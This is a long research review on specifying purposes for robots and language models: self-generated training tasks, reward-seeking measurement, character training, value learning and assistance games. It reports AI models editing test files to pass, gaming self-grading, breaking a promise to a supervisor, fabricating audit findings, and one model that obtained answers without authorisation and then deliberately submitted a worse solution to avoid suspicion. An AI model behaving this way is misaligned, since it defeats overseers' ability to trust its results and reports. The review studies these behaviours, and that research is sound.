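Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested whether a purpose can focus a robot's practice. They simulated a robot arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user told the robot to "learn to manipulate blue objects" or to do the same with green ones. A language model then picked the relevant objects from a list of objects in the scene.

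Cartoni and colleagues started from LEXA, an existing open-ended learning system. LEXA trains several models to predict what will happen next and rewards the robot for going where their predictions disagree, which encourages it to seek novelty. It also trains a separate policy to reproduce situations that the robot has photographed. The researchers added two rewards, one for bringing the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object and one for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres, and weighted all three rewards equally. They also started the arm near a relevant object.

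They then tested the robot on 24 goals, each given as a picture: 6 arm postures, 2 goals of reaching a cube, 8 of pushing one, and 8 of picking one up and putting it in a box. They compared the new system with LEXA and with their own rebuilt version of ALAN, whose code wasn't available. ALAN rewards changes in the environment and starts the gripper near objects.

The new system did much better than the other two with blue cubes, the colour the user had named. It learned to put them in boxes, which neither of the others had begun to learn. It did about as well as they did on postures but worse with cubes of the other colour, so the purpose made the robot less useful to someone who later changed their mind.

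Each result comes from only three training runs, or nine for LEXA, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the purpose from that of the new rewards, because LEXA received no reward for lifting, an obvious step towards putting a cube in a box. A useful further test would be to reward a robot for lifting cubes of any colour. If that robot learned nearly as much about blue cubes, most of the gains would come from the researchers' knowledge that lifting is worth practising.

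The robot learned more than the new rewards required. It could have earned both by holding a blue cube in the air, but it also learned to push cubes and put them in boxes. The novelty reward may have helped, since a cube held still soon becomes predictable. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a designer can let the robot choose its own goals and still direct what it practices.

A robot can also learn what is relevant from experience. Morelli and Santucci (2025), in *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, made a robot favour goals similar to those a user had already rewarded it for. They tested this in a grid world and on a real robot. The bias helped the robot collect more of the user's rewards, especially when there were many distracting goals, and the robot still explored on its own. This method doesn't need a list of objects, but the user has to supply some rewards first.

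### From vague requests to drives

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) used deliberately vague requests, unlike the unusually clear "blue objects". The three purposes were arranging apples by colour, sorting coloured cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each purpose, the researchers wrote 15 requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", to imitate people who don't know how robots work.

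A language model first turns the request into a precise description, asking the user questions until the user agrees that it has understood. A second model divides the description into missions and gives each a weight. A third writes a formula for each mission, called a *drive*, which measures how far the robot is from completing it and should equal zero only when the mission is complete. For the apples, two of the drives were

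$$d_{\text{hold red}} = |g - 1| + |x_{\text{hand}} - x_{\text{red}}| + |y_{\text{hand}} - y_{\text{red}}| \qquad d_{\text{red on right}} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{\text{red}})$$

where $g$ is 1 if the gripper is holding something and 0 if it isn't, and $x$ and $y$ are positions on the table. If the red apple is at $x = 0.2$, the second drive is 0.3. Moving the apple to 0.7 reduces it to zero. Two similar drives covered the green apple, which belonged on the left.

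Unlike the settings of a neural network, these formulas are short enough for a person to read and check. But their effect depends on how the robot arbitrates between them. The four missions were to pick up the red apple, place it, pick up the green apple and place it, and their respective weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 put them in that order. A robot that instead tried to minimise the weighted sum of all four drives would never let go of the green apple, because opening the gripper would raise both holding drives by 1 and the weighted sum by 0.8.

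To test the first stage, the researchers compared each description with one that they had written by hand. A program converted both texts into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculated their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A score of 1 means that the two texts have the same meaning according to the program, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When the model rewrote them without asking questions, a picture of the intended result improved the score significantly for two of the three purposes. When the model could ask questions, the scores were high for all three purposes, with or without a picture, but the picture reduced the average number of rounds of questions from 4.5 to 3. The longest conversation without a picture took 11 rounds.

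This is good evidence that asking questions helps, but weaker evidence that the model ended up with the right purpose, because similar wording can describe opposite results. "Put the red apple on the right and the green apple on the left" uses the same words as the instruction for the opposite arrangement. The score also measures similarity to a single description, although a user might accept other arrangements.

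An expert also judged the missions and drives, which was a more direct test. Descriptions that came from a conversation led to valid missions much more often than those that didn't. For the apples and baskets, the drives were nearly as good as those from the handwritten descriptions, but they were invalid in 6 of the 15 stacking cases. The researchers blame the descriptions, which tended to remain ambiguous when the task was complicated. They used the small model phi4 for the first two stages and GPT-4.1 for the third, both well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have no information about preferences the user hadn't mentioned.

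### Drives that vary between runs

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed a way to detect such gaps. When they ran the later stages repeatedly on a clear description, they got essentially the same drives each time, but with an ambiguous description the drives often differed and some were invalid. They suggest treating variation as a sign that the purpose is underspecified and asking the user more questions.

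Suppose a user asks for a stack of cylinders without specifying the order. One run might produce a drive that reaches zero when the largest is at the bottom, and another run a drive that reaches zero when the smallest is. The robot could then ask which the user wants before it touches anything. Taylor and colleagues had hoped for a learner that would detect the ambiguity in its tank photographs and ask about it, and this approach does something similar with little effort.

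A program that used this method would do better to compare which states of the world satisfy each set of drives than to compare the drives' formulas. For example, $|x - 0.5|$ and $(x - 0.5)^2$ are different formulas, but both are zero only at $x = 0.5$, so the user has nothing to clarify.

But the runs can agree even when the purpose is incomplete. If someone says "clear the table", every run might produce a drive that reaches zero when the table is empty, so the robot would remove a half-finished jigsaw. All the runs rely on the same model, so they can share an assumption that the user would reject. The researchers haven't yet tested a robot that uses variation between runs to decide when to ask.

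In a test of the complete system, a robot's purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box and to press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. This shows that drives written by a language model can guide a real robot to fulfill one simple purpose.

### Prohibitions and acceptable risk

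These experiments all used a handful of objects, and their purposes described something to achieve. People also want robots to avoid things, which the framework allows for through negative utilities and safety needs that take priority over missions. But neither Cartoni and colleagues nor Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested a prohibition. The red cube, for example, was only a distraction, and touching it carried no penalty.

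Prohibitions are harder to express as drives because they often concern how the robot reaches a goal. A robot can knock over a glass while putting both apples in the right places, and the four apple drives will end up the same as if it had been careful. Prohibitions are also most important during free exploration, when the robot hasn't yet learned what breaks. A user can correct the robot afterwards, as in the battery example, but by then it has already disturbed someone.

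Some of the same researchers now doubt that a designer can prevent every such incident. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Duro and Santucci, argues that full alignment is impossible for robots of this kind because people disagree about whose values should count and which values to include, values change, and nobody can encode all their exceptions. The paper proposes asking instead when the remaining risk is acceptable. It compares the problem to a playground, where children will sometimes fall, but builders can limit the height and soften the ground.

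In their view, the remaining risk must have credible limits, the people who impose it must be able to justify it to those who bear it, and the judgement must stay open to revision. They would introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test a robot and make sure its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. Experts would then decide where it could safely work. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital would let it learn under supervision and phase out unwanted behaviour. This would produce an "authorized envelope" of behaviours the robot may learn, and only then could people take it home.

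Supervised trials would give people a chance to discover prohibitions they hadn't thought to write down, an advantage over relying on a single conversation with a language model. Nobody has tried the whole process with an open-ended learning robot, and van Lier and colleagues do not specify who would oversee it. The robot would also need to recognise that a new behaviour lies outside the envelope before practising it in someone's kitchen. If the envelope is a penalty in a weighted sum, a strong enough drive will outweigh it.

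## Language models that set and grade their own tasks

The language models that wrote drives for robots can also write tasks for themselves. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution. People normally have to collect thousands of questions and answers for this training. A model that invents its own questions could keep training without them, but the questions must stay useful and the grades accurate.

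### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to both propose and solve small programming tasks. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the input and has to work out the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that gives 7. In an induction task, it sees half of a set of input-output pairs and has to write a program that fits all of them.

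A program checks the answers by running Python code. It also rejects proposed tasks whose code crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different results on two runs. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The model earns 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for proposing a task depends on $\bar r$, the fraction of its own attempts at the task that succeed:

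$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the reward for proposing the task is 0.75. If it solves the task in six of eight, the reward is 0.25. If it solves the task in every attempt or in none, the reward is 0.

The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, since one success in eight earns 0.875. But a very hard task will usually produce no successes at all. If the model's true chance of solving a task is $q$, the expected reward for proposing it, over eight attempts, is

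$$(1-q) - (1-q)^8$$

A task's average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when its chance of success, $q$, is about 0.26. A task with a 1% chance of success earns only 0.07 on average. With 64 attempts per task, the best value of $q$ would fall to about 0.06, so the number of attempts also affects how hard the tasks become.

The most successful 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code before self-play, which raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival of that size, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though self-play trained it only on code. Some models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, with the best reaching 45.8. Larger models gained more from self-play, with average scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters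 and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Rewarding the model for the tasks it proposed accounted for only a small part of the improvement. A general-purpose model that started at 39.8 reached 46.8 with the full method, and still reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve tasks. It reached only 43.8 when it was not shown its earlier tasks or told to write something different, which suggests that variety mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

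A version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 sometimes produced alarming reasoning. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". This doesn't establish that the model had any such objective. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so training didn't directly reward or penalize such thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't address how to manage a self-improving system safely and conclude that it would still need oversight.

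In Absolute Zero, the researchers fixed the kinds of task, the checking program and the formula for difficulty, and the model generated the tasks. The checking program connects these tasks to the purpose of better reasoning, and it stays the same however much the model changes. This works only if the model can't tamper with the program. Redwood Research trained two other models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to pass the tests by editing the test files.

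### Models that grade themselves

No program can check whether advice is wise or a poem is good. Zhao and colleagues recount that in 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* described a model that judged its own answers and learned from the judgements. The hope was that it would improve at both answering and judging. But when a model judges its own answers, its standards can change during training.

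*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, without giving it any criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself, and then gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. For instance, if most answers got a 7 and one got a 9, whatever was unusual about that one would become more common.

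Zhong ran this training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and each run produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed to have feelings, one presented itself as a loyal party member, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One gamed its own grading by announcing that it had written a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". Another called itself the Guardian Angel of China, though the original model always identified itself as Qwen.

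Zhong calls this a toy project and points out that many of the models that claimed to be conscious answered yes to any question. The experiment still shows how little self-grading alone determines what a model becomes. In half of the runs, the grading prompt also included a statement that the model could use the training to shape itself. But runs with identical wording also ended up different, so chance differences between early answers probably helped determine which quirks the model rewarded. Silver and Sutton's two-level reward at least lets a user correct the grades from outside.

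Better ways of grading can prevent some of this drift. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to question other models and discover behaviours that the researchers had hidden in those models' instructions. At first they rewarded each investigation separately, either for how alarming its findings were or for a correct result. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

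Rosu and Wang then had another model compare two investigations of the same target and choose the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, perhaps because a judge can more easily spot an unsupported conclusion beside a supported one. But when both investigations invent their findings, one still wins, so the judge could continue to reward invention. They also included targets with nothing hidden, which proved necessary to keep false alarms rare. When these targets made up half of the training, the auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality.

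Rosu and Wang could do this because they knew which targets had hidden behaviours. They had no equivalent record of which investigations were realistic, but the auditor's realism score still rose from 4.6 to 14.0.

### Purposes written in prose

Developers can also write criteria for all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and relies more on Claude's judgement than on rules. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, not to undermine human oversight, even when this conflicts with its other values.

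The Model Spec gives more weight to an order of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from companies that build products with the model, and then those from users. Many of its other provisions are defaults that these companies and users can change.

Such a document affects a model's character only if developers train on it. *An Introduction to Character Training* dates this practice to Claude 3 in 2024, when Anthropic added a stage of training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, answered them in keeping with that trait, and ranked its own answers. Anthropic then used the rankings for training. Claude was grading itself here too, but with written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the process relies heavily on text written by models, but that researchers closely check how each trait changes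 the model's behaviour.

A constitution still leaves a lot for the model to decide. Suppose a user asks it to make a failing software test pass, and the quickest way is to change the test. That is cheating if the test is right, but the correct fix if the test is wrong. The constitution can ask for honesty and attention to what the user really wants, but the model has to decide which case it is in. It may also have learned from thousands of coding tasks that passing tests brings reward.

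### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can behave this way without mentioning the grader, so reading its written reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect reward-seeking. Telling the model what the grader wants and watching how it responds doesn't work well either. When a prompt said that a grader and users had conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted.

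The team therefore used invented documents to instil beliefs. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as company style guides and meeting transcripts. These described what somebody preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, so that the trained model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

Most of the preferences were about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, then

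$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always used double quotation marks, whatever anyone preferred, would have a gap of zero.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The team compared every pair of parties at four checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the o3 training run) and trained 36 models from each checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's average advantage grew while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

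A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often each copy broke its promise:

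| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. A company that tested only this case would conclude that training had made its model more honest. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

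To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The team also tested the two models that had learned to edit their test files. After that training, the average gap on short tasks rose from 33 points to 86 in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood Research had independently judged that the first model had learned the behaviour more thoroughly.

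The evidence about o3 comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Training on invented documents might have changed the models in other ways, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew between checkpoints.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking, but a failed replication is hard to interpret here. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that the method didn't work on it.

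### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework to explain why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because every training environment has some source of reward.

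A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts at tasks. In 100 of them it works out what the grader rewards, and in the other 900 it uses a trick that works for only one kind of task. With five kinds of task, training rewards each trick 180 times and thinking about the grader 100 times. With 100 kinds, it rewards each trick only nine times, but it still rewards thinking about the grader 100 times.

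Even a rare habit can get more rewards than any single trick if training is varied enough. If the model thinks about the grader in one attempt in ten, this happens once there are more than 9 kinds of task. If it does so in one attempt in a hundred, it takes more than 99 kinds. *Physics of RL* found a similar trade-off in its toy model, where the boundary was roughly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales.

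The calculation leaves out how habits change during training. A strategy that becomes more common gets more chances to earn reward, so an early advantage can grow. The calculation also assumes that thinking about the grader is always as successful as the trick. If thinking about the grader wastes time or leads to mistakes, the trick may still win.

Varied training is also the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, as when putting coins in new places, away from the wall, taught the CoinRun agent to look for them. It may not work here, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in any task. Developers would need tasks in which doing what people want earns more reward than trying to satisfy the grader. The grader would then have to reward something other than what the model predicts, and the model could learn from its mistake.

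### Written character and reward pressure

Reward-seeking and arithmetic both carry over between tasks, and honesty or careful attention to a user's request might too. If so, varied training could also strengthen a character specified in writing, as long as the training doesn't reward acting against that character.

Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, and the graders for five of them can be fooled. An honest model earns 1 on each of the other 95 and nothing on these five, for an average of 0.95. A reward-seeker fools the five graders and earns 1 on all 100. The difference is small, but training repeatedly favours the reward-seeker. If the developers repair the five graders, both models earn 1 on every task, so the reward no longer favours either and the model's initial character matters more.

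Some evidence suggests that character can generalise. Models trained with reinforcement learning that directly rewards truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations have also improved on most of a large set of independent tests. Højmark and colleagues found another example by accident while making their user-pleasing model. Early versions often reverted to putting OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so the order of authority that OpenAI had trained into the model survived some further training against it.

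Claude models, which have a constitution, also show signs of attending to graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects several examples from Anthropic's reports. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that the model never mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

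The first two findings are about awareness, and a model that thinks about its grader could still do what its user wants. The third is harder to reconcile with a written commitment to honesty. But it is one episode and doesn't show how often the constitution prevents such behaviour.

The o3 results are also inconclusive because those checkpoints had no safety training. They show how reward pressure can affect a model when little opposes it. A better test would be to give character training to only one of two copies of a model, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and then compare their grader gaps.

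Character training may also work less well if it comes after a model has learned to seek reward. The model could learn what a character grader rewards without coming to value it, much as the late o3 checkpoint kept its promises when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. In earlier work with OpenAI, some of the same researchers found that training against scheming generalised significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders. This suggests that developers should establish a character before heavy reinforcement learning and fix graders that reward acting against it. Neither step guarantees success, but relying on a good text alone seems too optimistic.

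Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing for the case where reward pressure overrides the intended purpose. Developers would design a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance and try to make any reward hacking lead to it instead of to more dangerous motives, such as a long-term desire for power. They would thus specify a second, less ambitious purpose for a model that fails to adopt the first. But that purpose would also have to persist through training, and a reward-seeking model may behave unpredictably when nobody is grading it.

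## Machines that infer what people want

The designers of a value learner give it a single purpose, to serve certain people's preferences, and leave it to find out what those preferences are. Unlike a reward-seeking model, which tries to earn a good grade, a value learner would treat the grade as evidence about what people want, so it would gain nothing by cheating to get a good one.

### Dewey's value learners

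Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described an agent much like AIXI but without a reward signal. Its designers give it a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging how probable each one is, given the agent's experience. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_t, a_t) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far and $h$ is a complete history that might follow from it. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Dewey rejected ordinary reinforcement learning because of problems such as reward hacking.

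The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose delivery to the right place is worth 10, delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and the drone assigns a 70 per cent probability to the owner wanting lunch at work. Flying straight to work then has an expected value of 7. Phoning first subtracts 1 but reveals the right place, so it has an expected value of 9. The drone phones because the formula uses the probabilities at the end of the history, after the owner has answered.

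The same feature can give the drone a reason to manipulate its owner. Suppose it treats the owner's last word as conclusive, and strong winds let it reach the workplace only half the time but the house every time. If the owner wants lunch at work, the drone's expected value is 5, but this rises to 10 if it can talk the owner into saying "home". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents have a motive to steer what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. Roughly, a compensating term cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from a change in its values. But a term that cancelled every such gain would also remove the drone's reason to make an honest phone call.

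Dewey's formula requires the designer to write the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered training a machine on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, much as a program learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures. One difficulty is that the machine may later change how it describes the world. Suppose programmers teach it to value diamond by pointing to carbon atoms bonded to four others, and it then adopts a theory with only protons, neutrons and electrons. It will find no diamond anywhere unless it works out that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom.

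The labels can also be ambiguous, as with the tank photographs. If all the happy people in the data are real, puppets that imitate happiness may also fit the labels. As Soares notes, even a machine that asked about such ambiguities might spend one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about altitude before asking whether happy-looking figures need brains.

### Working backwards from behaviour

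Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Soares saw this as a step towards machines that do what their operators mean, but objected that existing versions covered only preferences about what a person observes. A machine built this way and told to hide an operator's friend could abandon the friend, spend the savings on the operator, and report that the friend was safe.

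To work backwards, the machine needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If one option is worth $d$ more than another, the person picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

When $d$ is 1, this is 0.73. Suppose a machine starts out thinking that a person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee by this amount, and then sees the person choose tea. By Bayes' rule,

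$$P(\text{prefers tea}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

A second choice of tea raises the probability to $0.73^2 / (0.73^2 + 0.27^2)$, or 88 per cent.

Now add a third possibility, that the person prefers coffee but usually picks the wrong drink. If the three hypotheses start equal, the results are:

| Hypothesis | Chance of choosing tea | At the start | After one tea | After two teas |
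|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, usually chooses well | 0.73 | 33% | 42% | 47% |
| Prefers coffee, usually chooses well | 0.27 | 33% | 16% | 6% |
| Prefers coffee, usually chooses wrongly | 0.73 | 33% | 42% | 47% |

After the person chooses two cups of tea, the machine assigns a probability slightly above one-half to the person preferring coffee. The probability it assigns to the person preferring tea will never exceed one-half, however many more cups of tea the person chooses.

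### Preferences and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the process, including all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour $\pi$. Let $-p$ be a planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

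$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who wants the opposite of everything another person wants, and gets every choice wrong, behaves exactly like that person. Watching the two in other situations wouldn't help distinguish them, because they would behave alike there too.

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and putting a minus sign in front of each hardly lengthens that program. Simplicity can even favour absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they value doing exactly what they do and so never make mistakes. Either needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation must also describe people's errors, such as letting irrelevant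 numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

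People judge each other's preferences all the time, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They give the example of a poker player who stays in a hand. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his are better. Her thoughts would differ in the two cases, so looking inside her head might help, but an observer would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented the opponent.

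Assuming that people usually choose what they prefer rules out the implausible explanation that a tea drinker loves coffee and keeps choosing tea by mistake, but it doesn't identify the particular situations in which people choose badly.

### Which assumptions help, and what happens when they are wrong

If people choose well on average and make random errors, how often they err can show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always takes tea may like it slightly more than coffee or far more. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who takes tea 73 per cent of the time values it 1 unit more than coffee, and someone who takes it 88 per cent of the time values it 2 units more. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a learner with the correct Boltzmann model will find a reward function that ranks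 all policies as the true one does.

That ranking may not carry over to a new environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing a similar kind of noisy behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easy test of whether a set of experts is varied enough. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments, and proved that it then needs only a few experiments to learn as much about the reward as theory allows. None of these results would help with the person who gets everything wrong, because that person violates the assumption that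 people choose well.

A smaller departure from the assumption can also mislead the machine. Suppose an office worker prefers coffee but takes tea 60 times out of 100 because the kettle is nearer than the coffee machine. If the machine assumes that people pick their favourite 73 per cent of the time, each extra cup of tea multiplies the odds that the worker prefers tea by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After 60 teas and 40 coffees, the machine puts those odds at more than 400 million to one. Watching for longer would make it more certain of this wrong conclusion.

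What a machine infers also depends on the discount factor it assumes. Suppose someone drinks instant coffee now rather than waiting three minutes for fresh coffee. If the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, it infers that they value fresh coffee at most 1.37 times as much as instant. If their true discount factor is 0.5, they could value fresh coffee up to 8 times as much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy case with two experts in which each pair of discount factors tried had a reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour. About 40 per cent of those reward functions worked badly on new tasks. In the main experiments only the true discount factors fitted, so varied data can sometimes expose a wrong assumption.

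Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve these models: adding details by hand, such as known biases, and learning the model from data. Learning it from data still requires normative assumptions. An assistant can also avoid inferring goals. The one in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the choices to the programmer.

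### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning the machine only watches, whereas in an assistance game it acts alongside the person. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by a set of states, a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant, a rule for how the state changes, and a set of possible goals $\theta$. The game draws a goal at random and reveals it only to the person. Both players then try to maximise the same quantity:

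$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the assistant. The designer fixes the range of goals, their initial probabilities and a model of how people act. The assistant estimates $\theta$ itself, sets its own subgoals, and drops a subgoal if the estimate changes.

A person who knows that the assistant is learning can act in ways that teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can go wrong if the assistant ignores this. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to add blocks to a structure, and the person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the person's next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is simply building expects someone who wants B to use the side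 half the time. If its initial probability for A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is 0.3, the result is 0.46, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and wrongly completes B. A block on top would only raise that probability. If the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, the person cannot get it to build A.

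To fix this, the robot can assume that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning produces an optimal joint strategy in a certain class of games. Some researchers had worried that such robots would misread people who weren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do. This helps when its initial belief is wrong, but someone who wants B and carelessly puts a block at the side may now get A.

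Optimal assistance is usually too hard to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for one version of the problem, in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. These methods approach about 63 per cent of the reward of the best joint policy. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

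### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a machine a reason to let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or press the off switch. The action is worth $U$ to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

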